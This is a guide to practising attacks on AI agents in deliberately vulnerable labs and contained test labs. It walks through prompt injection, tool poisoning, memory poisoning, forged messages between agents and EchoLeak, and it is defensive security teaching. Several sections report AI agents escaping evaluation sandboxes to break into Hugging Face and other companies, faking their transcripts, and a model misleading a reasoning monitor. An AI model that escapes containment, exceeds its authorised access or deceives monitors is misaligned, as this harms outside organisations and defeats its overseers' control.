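WithSecure's *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* is a banking chatbot adapted from a 2023 competition. It has only two tools, one that identifies the current user and one that fetches transactions. The learner types text that imitates a tool's reply, which makes the agent continue under another customer's identity.

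Two unrelated projects share the name AI Goat. The AI Security Consortium's *AI Goat* is an online shop's chatbot with eight challenges and three levels of defence. It generates new flags for each session, so players can't copy one another's answers. The other, by a developer who uses the name dhammon, runs the older Vicuna model locally and needs at least 16 GB of memory, according to SourcePulse's *ai-goat*. Both are better for practising on chatbots than on agents with tools.

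In the table, the figures for FinBot are from April 2026 and those for Damn Vulnerable AI Agent are from version 0.9.2. A dash means the project's description mentions no such feature.

| Lab | Model | Tools | Memory | Several agents | Hosting | Cost | Defence exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot | Real | Five MCP servers | Yes | Six | Website | Free | Inspecting tool calls |
| Damn Vulnerable MCP Server | Learner's choice | MCP | — | — | Own computer | Free, plus any model charges | — |
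| Damn Vulnerable AI Agent | Scripted, or real with an API key | Yes, including MCP | Yes | 19, two with agent-to-agent messages | Own computer | Free, plus charges for a real model | Hardened agent and three protected copies |
| Microsoft's Playground Labs | Real | Mock web page | Chat history | — | Own computer and Azure | Azure charges | Guardrails to attack |
| Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent | Real | Two | — | — | Own computer | Free with a local model | — |
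| MCPGoat | Scripted, or real and local | MCP | — | — | Own computer | Free | Repaired level and defended agent |
| GenAI Red Team Lab | Real, local | MCP and n8n | Document store | Attacking agents only | Own computer | Free | — |
| AI Goat (AI Security Consortium) | Real, local | — | Document store | — | Own computer | Free | Three defence levels |
| ai-goat (dhammon) | Real, local | — | — | — | Own computer | Free | — |
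| ProdBot | Real | Commands, simulated web, MCP | Yes | Six on the last level | Website | Free for up to 60 hours a month | — |

### Real and scripted models

A real model makes an exercise more realistic, but the results vary. FinBot may approve an invoice on one attempt and send the same invoice to a human reviewer on the next. Learners who see this early get used to repeating attacks, as they will have to on a working agent, but the variation is inconvenient for an instructor who has 15 minutes to run the exercise with 20 students.

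A scripted model is ordinary code that imitates a model's replies. It is free to run, needs no account and can respond to the same attack the same way every time, which makes it easy to compare an agent before and after a repair. But the learner may end up guessing which words the programmer anticipated. A subtle attack that would work on a real model can fail against a script, while a crude one succeeds.

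Success rates from such a lab need similar care. OpenA2A reports that between 0% and 86% of attacks from a test website succeed, depending on which of five of its agents they target. The set has seven attacks, so 86% means six of them. OpenA2A says that working agents meet the same attacks on the web. That may be true, but OpenA2A designed each of its own agents to fail in particular ways, so a buyer cannot use these percentages to judge other agents.

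The choice between a real and a scripted model matters less when the flaw is in ordinary code. A vulnerable tool that will read any file on the server will do so whether the request comes from a model, a script or the learner.

Where the attack does depend on a real model, replacing that model can break the challenge. Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent needs a model that can follow a strict format of thoughts, actions and observations. Starlog's *Inside the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* reports that only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and mistral-nemo were reliable enough, and that smaller models often broke the format before an attack could begin. A learner who switches to a cheaper model may conclude that the agent is secure when it simply doesn't work.

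A better model can also make a challenge nearly impossible. Ye and colleagues found that most current models resist crude injections. If the documented attack worked 2% of the time on a lab's new model, a learner who made ten independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

An update could also make a challenge trivial. In FinBot's first lab, the judge gives 40 to 69 points when the agent mentions one or two approval thresholds while explaining a decision. A new model that explained its decisions more fully might list several thresholds in response to an honest invoice, and the learner would pass 80 points without attacking anything. The second lab could become impossible, because it requires a supplier with a low trust rating and an agent assigns that rating. Oakley and Modalavasala already advise learners whose supplier gets a "standard" rating to register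 another, but this would no longer help if a new model rated almost every supplier "standard".

Downloading a model prevents unannounced updates. *Basileak* (2026), an OWASP project led by Julien Pottiez, offers a small downloadable model deliberately trained to be vulnerable to 12 types of prompt injection. The model generates its own text, so it is less artificial than a script. The project scores it 74.5 out of 100 for how reliably it fails in the intended way. Basileak sometimes repeats a fixed refusal up to three times before complying, and other models won't necessarily follow this pattern.

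Anyone running a lab with a remote model should record the model's name and the date each challenge last worked. The instructor should retest the known solutions before a class.

### Two learning orders

A web tester already understands access control and injection into databases, but probably hasn't attacked a target that can respond differently to the same input. A sensible order is:

1. Play ProdBot for an evening, repeating some of the successful attacks to see whether they still work.
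2. Work through MCPGoat's easy level. Start with command injection, file access and SQL injection, which will be familiar, then move on to poisoned tool descriptions and tools that change after approval. Try each attack again on the secure level.
3. Take FinBot's six labs in order. The missing ownership check in the third is a common web flaw, but the tester has to reach it by asking an assistant.
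4. Run the RAGBot comparison in Damn Vulnerable AI Agent and write it up as a finding for a client, claiming no more than OpenA2A does.

This tester can leave Microsoft's Crescendo labs until a client wants jailbreak testing.

A machine-learning engineer, by contrast, probably knows why a model confuses instructions with data but may never have broken into a web application.

1. Complete the lessons on access control and SQL injection in WebGoat.
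2. Read OWASP's *Insecure Agent Samples*, which contain deliberately unsafe code for LangChain, CrewAI and other agent frameworks, and look for the mistakes before running anything.
3. Attack Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent with one of the models known to work. One of its two attacks combines a false tool reply with SQL injection, so a better prompt alone would leave the database query unsafe. Then change the model and repeat the attacks, keeping a record of how often each one works.
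4. Use MCPGoat to compare the flawed code with the repaired code, challenge by challenge.
5. Finish with FinBot's third and sixth labs. After the sixth, the engineer should be able to explain why the invoice still went through and where in the system a check would have stopped it.

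## Building a practice lab and keeping it contained

A team can learn techniques in ready-made labs, but the agents there have different tools and permissions from its own agents. A team that wants to find out what an attacker could do to its email assistant needs a copy of that assistant, connected to a fake mail server full of invented mail. Calls to the model may cost only a few hundred dollars for a small lab, so most of the expense is the engineers' time.

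The lab also needs containment, because a successful attack will send real email if the lab has any outside connection. Containment has to be much stronger if the attacker is itself a capable agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models break into outside organisations during security tests in 2026.

### Copying the agent and replacing its surroundings

The most faithful copy runs the production harness with the same tool definitions and permission settings, and changes only the addresses it connects to. This takes longer than writing a small imitation, because production code usually needs a login service, a database and other things the lab must provide. An imitation might take an afternoon, but it will contain only the flaws its author thought of. If the real file tool fails to check who owns a file, the imitation probably won't have the same fault.

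Mock agents are useful when variety matters more than accuracy, but a team testing one assistant doesn't need that variety. According to SC Media (2026), NVIDIA researchers Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen used AI to create 1,000 mock agents as targets for training an attacking model, because building thousands of agents themselves would have taken too long.

The next step is to replace the services behind the tools with mocks. The simplest mock returns the same reply to every request, which is enough for a calendar that the assistant only reads. The mock mail server has to keep a record of what has happened so that the tester can check whether a message was really sent or deleted. It should store outgoing messages without delivering them, and reject any request the real server would reject. If the real server blocks bulk deletion and the mock allows it, the lab will have a flaw that the deployed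 agent doesn't.

The mailbox should contain synthetic data, meaning invented people, messages and invoices. Copying a real mailbox would be quicker and more realistic, but every test would expose real correspondence to the testers and any outside model provider. Removing names gives limited protection, because an invoice or a project often identifies people. A language model can write a few hundred messages cheaply, but somebody should read a sample and add the long threads, newsletters and misdirected replies found in a real inbox.

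Invented names need checking too. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, chose a fictional company name that matched a real domain, and models attacked the real company. Nobody can register domains ending in .test or .example, because internet standards reserve those endings, so using them avoids this problem.

Some records should carry a mark, such as an invoice number that appears nowhere else. If that number turns up in an outgoing message, the tester knows which record leaked. Generating new marks for every run takes a little more scripting, but then if Monday's mark appears in Tuesday's run, the tester knows the reset failed. The marks should look ordinary, since a model may handle an invoice labelled "CANARY" more cautiously. Searching only for the exact number will miss a leak if the assistant paraphrases the invoice, so the tester should also check the recipient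 and the amount.

### Planting flaws and keeping the rest fixed

A copy of a real agent may already have flaws, but the team should plant a few known ones anyway. If testers miss a planted flaw, their failure to find others is little evidence that there are none. Each planted flaw needs a switch that restores the repaired version, like MCPGoat's secure level. Four switches give 16 combinations, so it is simplest to turn on one flaw at a time and test combinations later.

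The team should then pin the versions of the model, the harness, the MCP servers and the operating system. Providers of hosted models often offer both a dated version and a general name that points to the newest release. Using the dated version avoids unannounced updates that can disrupt a ready-made lab, at least until the provider retires that version. A pinned lab falls behind whenever production upgrades, so the team must then update it and repeat the tests.

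The lab should log every tool call with its arguments, result, time and run number. The harness is the easiest place to do this, but a log that the agent can alter is poor evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, examined an OpenAI evaluation in which agents looked for ways to fake their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. A practice lab can get similar protection from a proxy, a program that passes on each tool call and keeps its own log on a machine the agent can't reach, though this adds a component to maintain.

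Finally, the lab has to return to the same state before each run. Deleting whatever the last run created is fast but easy to get wrong, particularly if the agent has a memory. In a test for Red Hat, a software company, Roy Belio prompted an agent called OpenClaw to write hostile content into its memory or configuration files. With all his defences on, the two kinds of attack still succeeded 33% and 50% of the time. A reset that restored the mailbox but kept those files would let one successful attack affect every later run.

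Restoring a complete snapshot is safer. If each restore takes a minute, the resets for 1,000 runs in sequence will take almost 17 hours. Running several copies at once shortens this, provided that the copies share nothing they can write to.

### A local or a hosted model

If the production assistant uses a hosted model, the lab normally should too, so that the results apply to the assistant people use. But the provider charges for every call and receives all the lab's data. A model on the team's own hardware keeps the data private, but an attack that works on it half the time may rarely work on the production model.

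A local model is the better choice for testing permissions. Belio tested whether the platform around OpenClaw would still stop attacks if the model obeyed every attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all his attack prompts, so he ran an open model with its refusals removed on a single 80 GB graphics processor. He sent 91 prompts to each of three configurations. With no controls, attacks on credentials succeeded 50% to 67% of the time. When he moved the tools into a separate container that held no credentials, none of these attacks succeeded.

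Red Hat sells the platform Belio tested, and the 91 prompts covered 15 types of attack, with only about six prompts for each. But his main finding doesn't depend much on the exact percentages, because the separate container had no credentials to steal.

Lanyado and Cohen claim that a small, specially trained open model cost 75 to 125 times less per run than models from frontier providers. They work for a company that sells the hardware for running such models, and they compared attacking models, not targets. A small lab may save too little for the difference to matter.

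### A small lab, with its costs

Suppose a company's assistant reads mail, searches shared files, keeps notes between sessions and sends replies. Its lab could consist of the production harness, the same dated version of the hosted model that production uses, a mock mail server with 300 invented messages, and an MCP server that serves 50 invented documents. A proxy logs the tool calls and holds the model's API key. The team plants four flaws in this lab.

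| Planted flaw | Marked record | Evidence of a successful attack | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send mail to anyone | An invoice with a unique number | The mail server holds a message to an outside address containing the invoice | Outside mail waits for approval |
| The file tool ignores ownership | Another employee's payroll file | The proxy's log shows that the tool returned the file | The tool checks who owns the file |
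| The assistant saves notes from mail without review | A false bank account number for a supplier | In a new session, the assistant gives the user the false number | The user approves notes taken from outside mail |
| The harness accepts changes to tool descriptions | A new description with a unique phrase | The log shows a call to the changed tool before anyone approved the change | The harness disables the tool until someone approves the change |

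Ordinary code can check all four conditions, so the lab doesn't need a model as a judge. The tester should first test each check on one success and one failure made by hand, because a faulty check would spoil the whole series.

The team writes five attacks for each flaw and runs each attack 20 times on the flawed version and 20 times on the repaired one, for a total of 800 runs. It also tries ten ordinary requests ten times each with all the flaws on, then repeats them with all the repairs on. Those 200 runs show whether the repairs have made the assistant less useful. The prices below are assumptions, so a team should replace them with its provider's current ones.

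| Item | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 6 per run, 1,000 runs | 6,000 |
| Input | 8,000 tokens per call at $3 per million | 48 million tokens, $144 |
| Output | 400 tokens per call at $15 per million | 2.4 million tokens, $36 |
| Total model cost | | $180 |

The output token estimate is the easiest to get wrong. A model that reasons at length and produces 4,000 tokens per call would raise the total to $504. A trial of 20 runs would give the team real averages.

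On a rented graphics processor at an assumed $2 an hour, 6,000 calls of ten seconds each would take about 17 hours and cost $33, which is $147 less than the hosted model. That saving would pay for less than two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and installing the local model could easily take longer. If building the lab takes one engineer two weeks, labour costs $8,000 at the same rate. This team should use the hosted model. A team that repeated the whole series every night would spend about $65,700 a year on hosted calls and might reasonably choose the local model.

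### Containment before the first attack

The lab must hold no production credentials. A configuration file copied from production or a developer's saved login can easily bring them in by accident. In Belio's uncontrolled configuration, the container that ran the tools also held 22 sensitive settings, including API keys. The email lab needs one real secret, the key for the hosted model, and only the proxy should have it. The team should create a separate key for the lab so they can cancel it without affecting anything else.

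The network should block all outbound traffic by default and then allow only the connection from the proxy to the model. A rule that looks right may still leave a gap. Belio's network policy let the container query any DNS server, and he was able to send a file out through those queries. Allowing only the internal DNS service's address doesn't fix this on that platform, because the address changes before the rule applies.

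Spending and time limits protect against an agent that gets stuck in a loop. The email lab could end each run after 20 model calls or five minutes, and stop the series when spending reaches $300. If every run reached 20 calls, the series would cost $600, so the cap would interrupt it halfway. The team should check that the cap blocks further calls, since some budget tools only send a warning.

The lab should also have a single command that halts the runs, revokes the model's API key, cuts the network and preserves the logs, and at least two people should know how to use it. The team should write down in advance what requires a stop, such as a connection to an unlisted address or a real credential in a log. Otherwise, whoever is on duty will have to decide under pressure whether something odd is just part of the exercise.

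Before any attack, the team tests the lab's isolation as a last step. From every machine in the lab, it tries to reach a web server it owns, the production mail server and the files of another run. It also looks up a public internet name and sends a message through the mock mail server to the team's own outside address. All of these should fail or go undelivered. The team then tries the web server and the name lookup from an ordinary office computer, where both should work. This check is needed because a mistyped address could look like good isolation. A script can repeat the test in minutes before each series.

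### Labs that hold an attacking agent

People who attack the email assistant type messages and plant files, and the assistant can respond only with the tools it has. A container on a closed network is usually enough unless the assistant can run code. A capable attacking agent can run code for hours and try everything within reach, and testers often turn off its usual safeguards to measure what it can do. The agent's lab needs separate virtual machines, no services shared between runs and a live monitor that can end a run.

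OpenAI's July incident began in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). But they could install software from an internal package service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service.

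Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so these counts are approximate. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

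OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package service, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

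Unsolvable tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, solvable tasks or permission to give up would have given the agents less reason to look elsewhere.

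OpenAI has since removed the package service from that research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, and it is adding tripwires and faster ways to halt evaluations. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it improved them with hindsight from this incident, so they may do less well on a different kind of failure.

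In the incidents at Irregular, the internet connection was already on, so the models didn't need to escape. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in a review of 141,006 runs. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that this was false. One model took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into another company's application.

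Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a lab with the same fault would have at most about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 runs, so clean logs can't replace testing the isolation directly.

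ComplexDiscovery reports a similar case at Meta, which confirmed that its evaluator's mistake gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at an outside company. Meta has not confirmed a report that the model also altered the outside company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. Irregular says the disclosures after Anthropic's all concern the same underlying issue.

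Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and is expanding its manual review of runs. It also plans to recheck the set-up and the fictional names before each run. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also sets rules for outside testers who run its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards:

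- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can reach only the model's API, with the keys kept outside. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false.
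- A live monitor knows the permitted scope and ends any run that goes beyond it.

Irregular reasonably argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. But when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 such access in one of its own tests, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic now considers internet access for pre-release models case by case, depending on whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

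The companies disagree about how much the models were to blame. Irregular doesn't believe its incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's behaviour. Anthropic first called its cases closer to operational failures, but now thinks its models were reckless and too ready to believe that real systems were simulated. When its researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction in the prompt is useful, but it can't replace a closed network.

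A monitor can also be misled. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tested it on the transcript, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An alarm on the network connection would not depend on the agent's explanation. A team that can't provide both such an alarm and someone to respond to it during runs should practise with human attackers or a fixed list of attacks instead of AI attackers.

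## The attacks to practise and what each teaches

The attacks worth practising fall into six classes: hijacking the agent's goal, misusing its legitimate tools, supplying it with hostile tools, poisoning its memory or documents, exploiting trust between agents, and exploiting ordinary flaws in the underlying software. In all six, the lasting fix is to change permissions or ordinary code. New instructions for the model, or a filter on what it reads, may stop the attack the tester found but not a reworded version.

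### Hijacking the goal through content

This attack works only if an outsider can put text where the agent will read it and the agent has a tool worth misusing. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists email, shared documents and service-desk tickets as entry points. It also includes screenshots and scanned invoices, because an agent may extract the text from an image.

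Suppose the owner asks the email assistant to summarise an invoice that contains a request for a copy of last month's correspondence, and the assistant sends it. The assistant's mistake is to follow an instruction in a document it was only asked to summarise. An attacker can also write the instruction so that it takes effect only after a later event, such as the owner's next message.

In the trace, the tester looks for the first tool call that the owner's request doesn't explain. The call's arguments often show what caused it. If the assistant sends an email to an address that appears only in the invoice, the invoice almost certainly caused the call. The assistant's final answer is unreliable evidence because it may contain a good summary and not mention the email.

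Challenge 6 of Damn Vulnerable MCP Server teaches this well. In harishsg993010's *Challenges Guide*, the learner writes data to try to make the model run unauthorised commands, using a document-processing tool that passes outside content to the model unchecked. A beginner who wants to watch someone else first can use OWASP's walkthrough of goal manipulation in the original FinBot demo.

No known fix stops a model from confusing data with instructions, but the harness can restrict what the model can do afterwards. MITRE recommends limiting tool calls once untrusted data enters the model's input, by blocking them or asking the user to confirm. The restriction has to last as long as the untrusted text remains in the input. If the harness lifts it at the user's next message, an injected instruction to act after that message will still work. The restriction makes an assistant that reads outside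 mail all day much less convenient, so a company might apply it only to messages sent to outside addresses.

Telling the model to treat documents as data is the weaker repair. MITRE also lists such guidelines as a mitigation, but considers them most effective alongside controls that check inputs and tool use. A tester who retries only the original attack may report the problem as fixed when the model has merely become better at recognising that wording.

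### Misusing legitimate tools

A tool that nobody has tampered with can still cause harm if it can do more than the agent's task requires. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to read one project folder may save time by giving it a general file tool, then run that tool under a service account that can open every folder. The agent passes on any request from a user or any instruction in a document, and the tool accepts it without any check on whether the user should see the file.

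The attacker may well be an employee. MITRE points out that agents can have tools that their users can't reach directly, so someone without access to the payroll folder might get a file from it by asking the assistant. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts among the causes of tool misuse, so harm can also occur without an attacker. For example, an assistant told to "clear out the old invoices" could delete records that the company has to keep.

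Every call in the trace will look normal, with correct syntax and a successful result. The evidence is in the arguments, such as a path outside the project folder. Before reading any traces, the tester needs a list of what each kind of user should be able to access. Without one, the tester can mistake unauthorised access to the payroll file for normal use of the file tool.

In Challenge 3 of Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, the file browser has more access than its purpose requires. The learner only has to use it as provided and notice what it returns, which shows that some attacks on agents don't need a clever prompt.

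The fix is to limit what the tool can do. Its code can restrict it to the permitted folder, and it can run with the permissions of the user who made the request. Under MITRE's rule, an agent that represents one person should have no permission that person lacks. Aikido, a security vendor, describes a further principle from OWASP's list, "least agency", as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Allowing the email assistant to write only to colleagues limits its access, but something could still cause it to send the same colleague 4,000 messages. A cap of 20 messages per session limits its autonomy as well.

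A developer might instead remove the file tool from the list the model sees, while the server still accepts calls to it. The tester can check for this by calling the server directly.

### Hostile tools

An agent is vulnerable to this attack when it uses a tool whose description, code or server belongs to somebody else. The user typically approves the tool once, and the harness then accepts whatever arrives under the tool's name.

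MITRE divided tool poisoning into three types on 31 July 2026, and they need different evidence:

- A poisoned definition has instructions for the model in its description, parameter names or help text. The harness puts the definitions of all connected tools into the same input, so this one can influence the agent even if nobody calls it. The user's screen may show only part of the text.
- Poisoned code does the harm itself, without persuading the model. One example is an email tool that sends the requested message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient.
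- A poisoned response mixes hostile text with a legitimate result.

A tool's name can also mislead. In Challenge 5 of Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tool by offering one with the same name.

A trace that contains only tool calls will miss much of this. If a tool's definition is poisoned, the trace may show the assistant opening an unrelated file, but the tester can find out why only if the trace also includes the definitions exactly as the model received them. If the tool's code is poisoned, the agent's trace looks normal because the assistant called the right tool with the right arguments, and the extra recipient appears only in the mail server's log.

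The weather tool in Challenge 4 is the best exercise for attacks in which a tool's definition changes after approval. harishsg993010 suggests using the tool several times and watching for differences. A learner should save the definition before the first call and compare later versions with it, because the repair works the same way.

The harness can store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition (a short value computed from its text) and disable the tool if the fingerprint changes. It should also identify each tool by both server and name. These checks catch altered definitions and distinguish tools with the same name, but the operator of a remote server can still change the code behind an unchanged definition. For a tool that handles sensitive data, the company can run its own reviewed copy, with fixed network destinations and only the credentials it needs. The company should send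 a remote tool only data it is willing to let the operator see.

Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording at installation is weaker because it misses later changes and hidden code. Download counts don't help much either, because MITRE describes attackers who publish legitimate versions, collect downloads and GitHub stars, and then release a malicious update. MITRE cites a report of a backdoor in a real email tool for MCP, and warns that installed copies may remain harmful after the registry removes the package.

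### Poisoned memory and documents

Agents with a memory save facts in one session and use them in another. If an outsider can add information to that memory, or to a document index the agent uses, the agent may later treat it like anything else stored there. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* puts memory, document stores and the model's current input in one category.

This attack works because the saved information is separated from its source. For example, a stranger emails that a supplier has moved to a new bank, and the assistant saves the account number in its notes. The harness loads the notes at the start of the next session without the email, so the model can't tell that the number came from a stranger. To attack the document index, the attacker doesn't need the agent to save anything, only a way to put a file in a folder that the company indexes. MITRE adds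 that an attacker can write a document to match a particular question, so that the search returns it whenever somebody asks that question.

A false account number contains no instruction, so an injection filter has little to detect. The attack also splits the evidence between two traces. The earlier trace shows the email and the call that saved the note, and the later one shows the agent using a number already in its notes. Someone who reads only the later trace may think the model invented the number. If the tester puts a unique mark in the planted text, they can search earlier traces for the session in which it entered.

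MemoryBot, in Damn Vulnerable AI Agent, is a good place to practise planting something in one session and checking whether it still has an effect in another. It's worth planting a harmless false fact as well as an instruction, because the two may need different defences.

The fix is to control who and what can write to the store. MITRE recommends authorising each write for a particular user, agent and session, recording the source of every update, and keeping good earlier versions to restore. In the email assistant, notes taken from outside mail could wait for the user's approval and keep the sender's address. In a document index, outside uploads could go to a separate folder, and the harness would still treat them as untrusted when it retrieves them.

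Deleting the false note is necessary but doesn't fix the vulnerability, since the attacker can send another email. MITRE also says that filtering content doesn't replace access control or records of where a memory came from.

### False trust between agents

An agent that acts on another agent's messages may not check who sent them or on whose authority. Suppose the company adds a payments agent that takes requests from the email assistant. The payments agent's developer assumes these requests come from employees, because employees use the assistant. An outsider could exploit this by forging a message from the assistant or by hijacking the assistant to send one.

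In both cases, the payments agent's trace shows a correctly formatted request followed by a payment, so the tester has to compare it with the assistant's trace. If the assistant sent no such message, somebody forged it. If the assistant did send it but no employee had asked for a payment, something the assistant read probably misled it. Comparing the traces is much easier if every message has an identifier that appears in both.

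A learner who poses as another agent in Damn Vulnerable AI Agent should also send the same request as an ordinary user. Comparing the two replies shows how much authority the false identity adds.

Digital signatures prevent forgery, but a hijacked assistant will still sign a hostile request. Each request therefore also needs to carry the identity and permissions of the employee behind it. The harness, not the model, has to set these, and the payment service has to check them. A junior clerk's assistant could then request only the payments that the clerk may make. An attacker who hijacked the finance director's assistant would still have the director's permissions, so large payments need a separate approval.

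Developers sometimes put a secret phrase in both agents' instructions and tell them to trust only messages that include it. The phrase doesn't reliably authenticate messages, because either model might reveal it. Adding another model to review the messages helps, but that model also reads text the attacker controls.

### Ordinary flaws beneath the agent

The services an agent calls often have the same flaws as any other software. An outsider can influence the requests the model writes, but the services' developers may assume that only their own agent will call them and that whatever it sends is safe.

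The assistant's file server might return a document without checking who owns it. Its customer database might run part of a search phrase as a command, an injection flaw that parameterised queries prevent. Its chat window might display the model's answer as a web page, including any images. The user's browser loads each image by sending a request to the image's address, and whoever controls that address can see the request. If a hijacked model puts private data in the address, the browser sends them the data when it tries to load the image.

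The first two attacks leave evidence in the agent's trace, such as a returned file that belongs to another employee or a search for one customer that returns the whole table. In the image attack, the trace ends at the agent's answer, and the leak appears only in the browser's network log. The tester should therefore run the agent through the real chat window as well as through its API.

MCPGoat's SQL injection challenge is a good exercise because its repairs include both a keyword filter, which the learner can get around, and a parameterised query. Ownership checks and safe display work like the parameterised query. The file server should compare the file's owner with the user on every request, and the chat window should not load images or links from addresses that the model wrote.

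Telling the model not to request other people's files, or filtering one link format, does not fix the underlying fault. A tester can often show this by sending the request directly to the service, without using the model.

### From a price list to a payment

Real attacks may combine several of these classes. The chain below starts with an untrusted document and ends with a payment to the wrong account. It assumes the email assistant can keep notes and the payments agent can edit supplier records.

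1. An outsider emails the company a price list that appears to come from a regular supplier. The mail system files the attachment in a shared folder. Between two tables of prices is a notice of new bank details, worded so that a reader would save them for future invoices.
2. On Monday an employee asks the assistant to compare the new prices with the old ones. The file tool returns the whole document. The assistant makes the comparison and also saves the account number in its notes as a fact about the supplier.
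3. On Thursday the employee asks the assistant to get this month's invoices paid. The harness loads the notes, and the price list is no longer in the input. The assistant asks the payments agent to update the supplier's account and pay $8,400.
4. The payments agent accepts the request because it comes from the assistant, and calls the tool that edits supplier records.
5. The record service checks that the payments agent may edit suppliers, which it may. It saves the new number, and the money goes to the outsider.

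Each component did roughly what its developer intended. Thursday's trace contains no hostile text, and the employee did ask for the invoices to be paid. The error becomes clear only when someone follows the account number back to Monday.

The theft would have been stopped if the record service had held every change of bank details until accounts staff had phoned the supplier on the number already on file. The service's code must enforce this hold whatever the agents send. Ordinary code, rather than an agent, should also produce the approval screen, because a hijacked agent could describe the change misleadingly. Suppliers seldom change banks, so staff are less likely to approve changes by habit than if they had to confirm every email.

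The other possible fixes are less reliable here. Signing messages between the agents would not have helped, because the assistant really did send the request. Requiring approval for notes would probably have broken this attack chain, but the outsider could avoid needing notes by sending the same notice on the day the invoices are due. An injection filter might catch the price list, though a plausible supplier announcement doesn't look much like an attack. All of these are still worth having, but only the check in the record service protects the bank details against attacks by any route through the agents.

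To confirm the repair, the tester sends an account change directly to the record service, which should hold the change. Then the tester runs the whole chain with the check on and the other defences off. If the money still goes to the outsider, there is another way to change the payment, perhaps through a field on the invoice.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

The same combinations occur in commercial products. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account.

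The email read like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal files. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The filter that should have removed outside links missed this one, and the employee's chat window tried to load the image.

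The remaining defence was that the chat window could load images only from approved addresses, so a request to an unknown site would have failed. But the approved addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so at most the employee might have seen a broken image.

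EchoLeak combined a hijacked goal, an assistant that could read everything its user could, and unsafe display of the answer. The flaw in the Teams service was also an ordinary web flaw. Reddy and Gujral classify it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim found it, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A manager comparing two reports needs to know whose score each one uses.

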